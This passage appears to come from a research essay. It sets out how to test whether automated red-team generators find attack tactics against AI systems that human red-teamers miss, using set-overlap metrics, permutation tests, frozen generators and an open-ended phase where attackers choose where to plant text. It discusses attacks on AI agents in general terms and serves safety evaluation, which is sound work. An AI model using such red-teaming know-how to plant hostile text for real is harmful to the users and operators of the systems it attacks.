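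OpenAI has observed that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or produce novel but ineffective attacks. The comparison should therefore include only attacks that work again on most of several repeat runs. The researchers would take equal-sized samples of these attacks from group A, group B and the generator. Before labelling, they could have a model rewrite every attack in the same plain style, so that labellers couldn't easily guess who wrote it. The researchers would have to check that the rewriting hadn't removed the tactic, since an attack may work because of its strange format or odd spelling.

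Let A, B and M be the sets of tactics that labellers find in the samples from group A, group B and the machine. Group B supplies the held-out attacks. The machine's coverage of them is

|M ∩ B| / |B|

where the bars count the tactics in a set and ∩ means those in both sets. To know whether the machine's coverage is high or low, we compare it with how well the other people cover the same tactics:

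|A ∩ B| / |B|

For tactics that people lack, group A serves as the reference. We compare the share of the machine's tactics that are missing from A with the share of group B's tactics that are missing from A:

|M \ A| / |M|, compared with |B \ A| / |B|

Here M \ A means the tactics in M that are not in A. Suppose labellers find 40 tactics in group B's attacks and 40 in the machine's. If group A used 30 of group B's tactics and the machine used 28, group A covers 75% of them and the machine covers 70%. In this example, the machine covers group B's tactics nearly as well as group A does.

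Suppose also that 16 of the machine's tactics (40%) are missing from group A, compared with 10 of group B's (25%). The machine's tactics then differ from group A's more than group B's do. If group B used seven of those 16 tactics, neither group used the other nine. These nine may be tactics that humans have not used, and the researchers could check by searching published attacks, older competitions and, if the owners agree, private logs.

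Researchers could check how much of the difference is due to chance by randomly reassigning people to the two groups many times and repeating the calculation. If the machine's share of missing tactics were higher than the held-out humans' in nearly every division, the difference would be unlikely to depend on how people were divided. Researchers should also repeat the labelling at a coarser level, to distinguish a machine that adds only new techniques within known families from one that adds a new way for attacks to work.

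The simplest way to keep the human attacks out of training is to freeze the generator before the contest starts, because it can't have learned from attacks that people haven't written yet. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition with new scenarios and current models, ideally every quarter, and a developer could enter a frozen generator in the next round. The organisers would have to ask contestants whether they used language models to write their attacks, because a model's suggestions would add machine tactics to the human record and make the generator appear to cover human tactics better than it does.

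A contest with fixed scenarios still couldn't test whether people can find new scenarios or classes of attack. The researchers could test this by adding a second part in which people and generators receive only a description of a working system and a harm to cause. Each attacker would choose where to plant text, how many steps to take and what to pretend to be. Success would be harder to score and tactics harder to match across attackers, but people could use any advantage they have.
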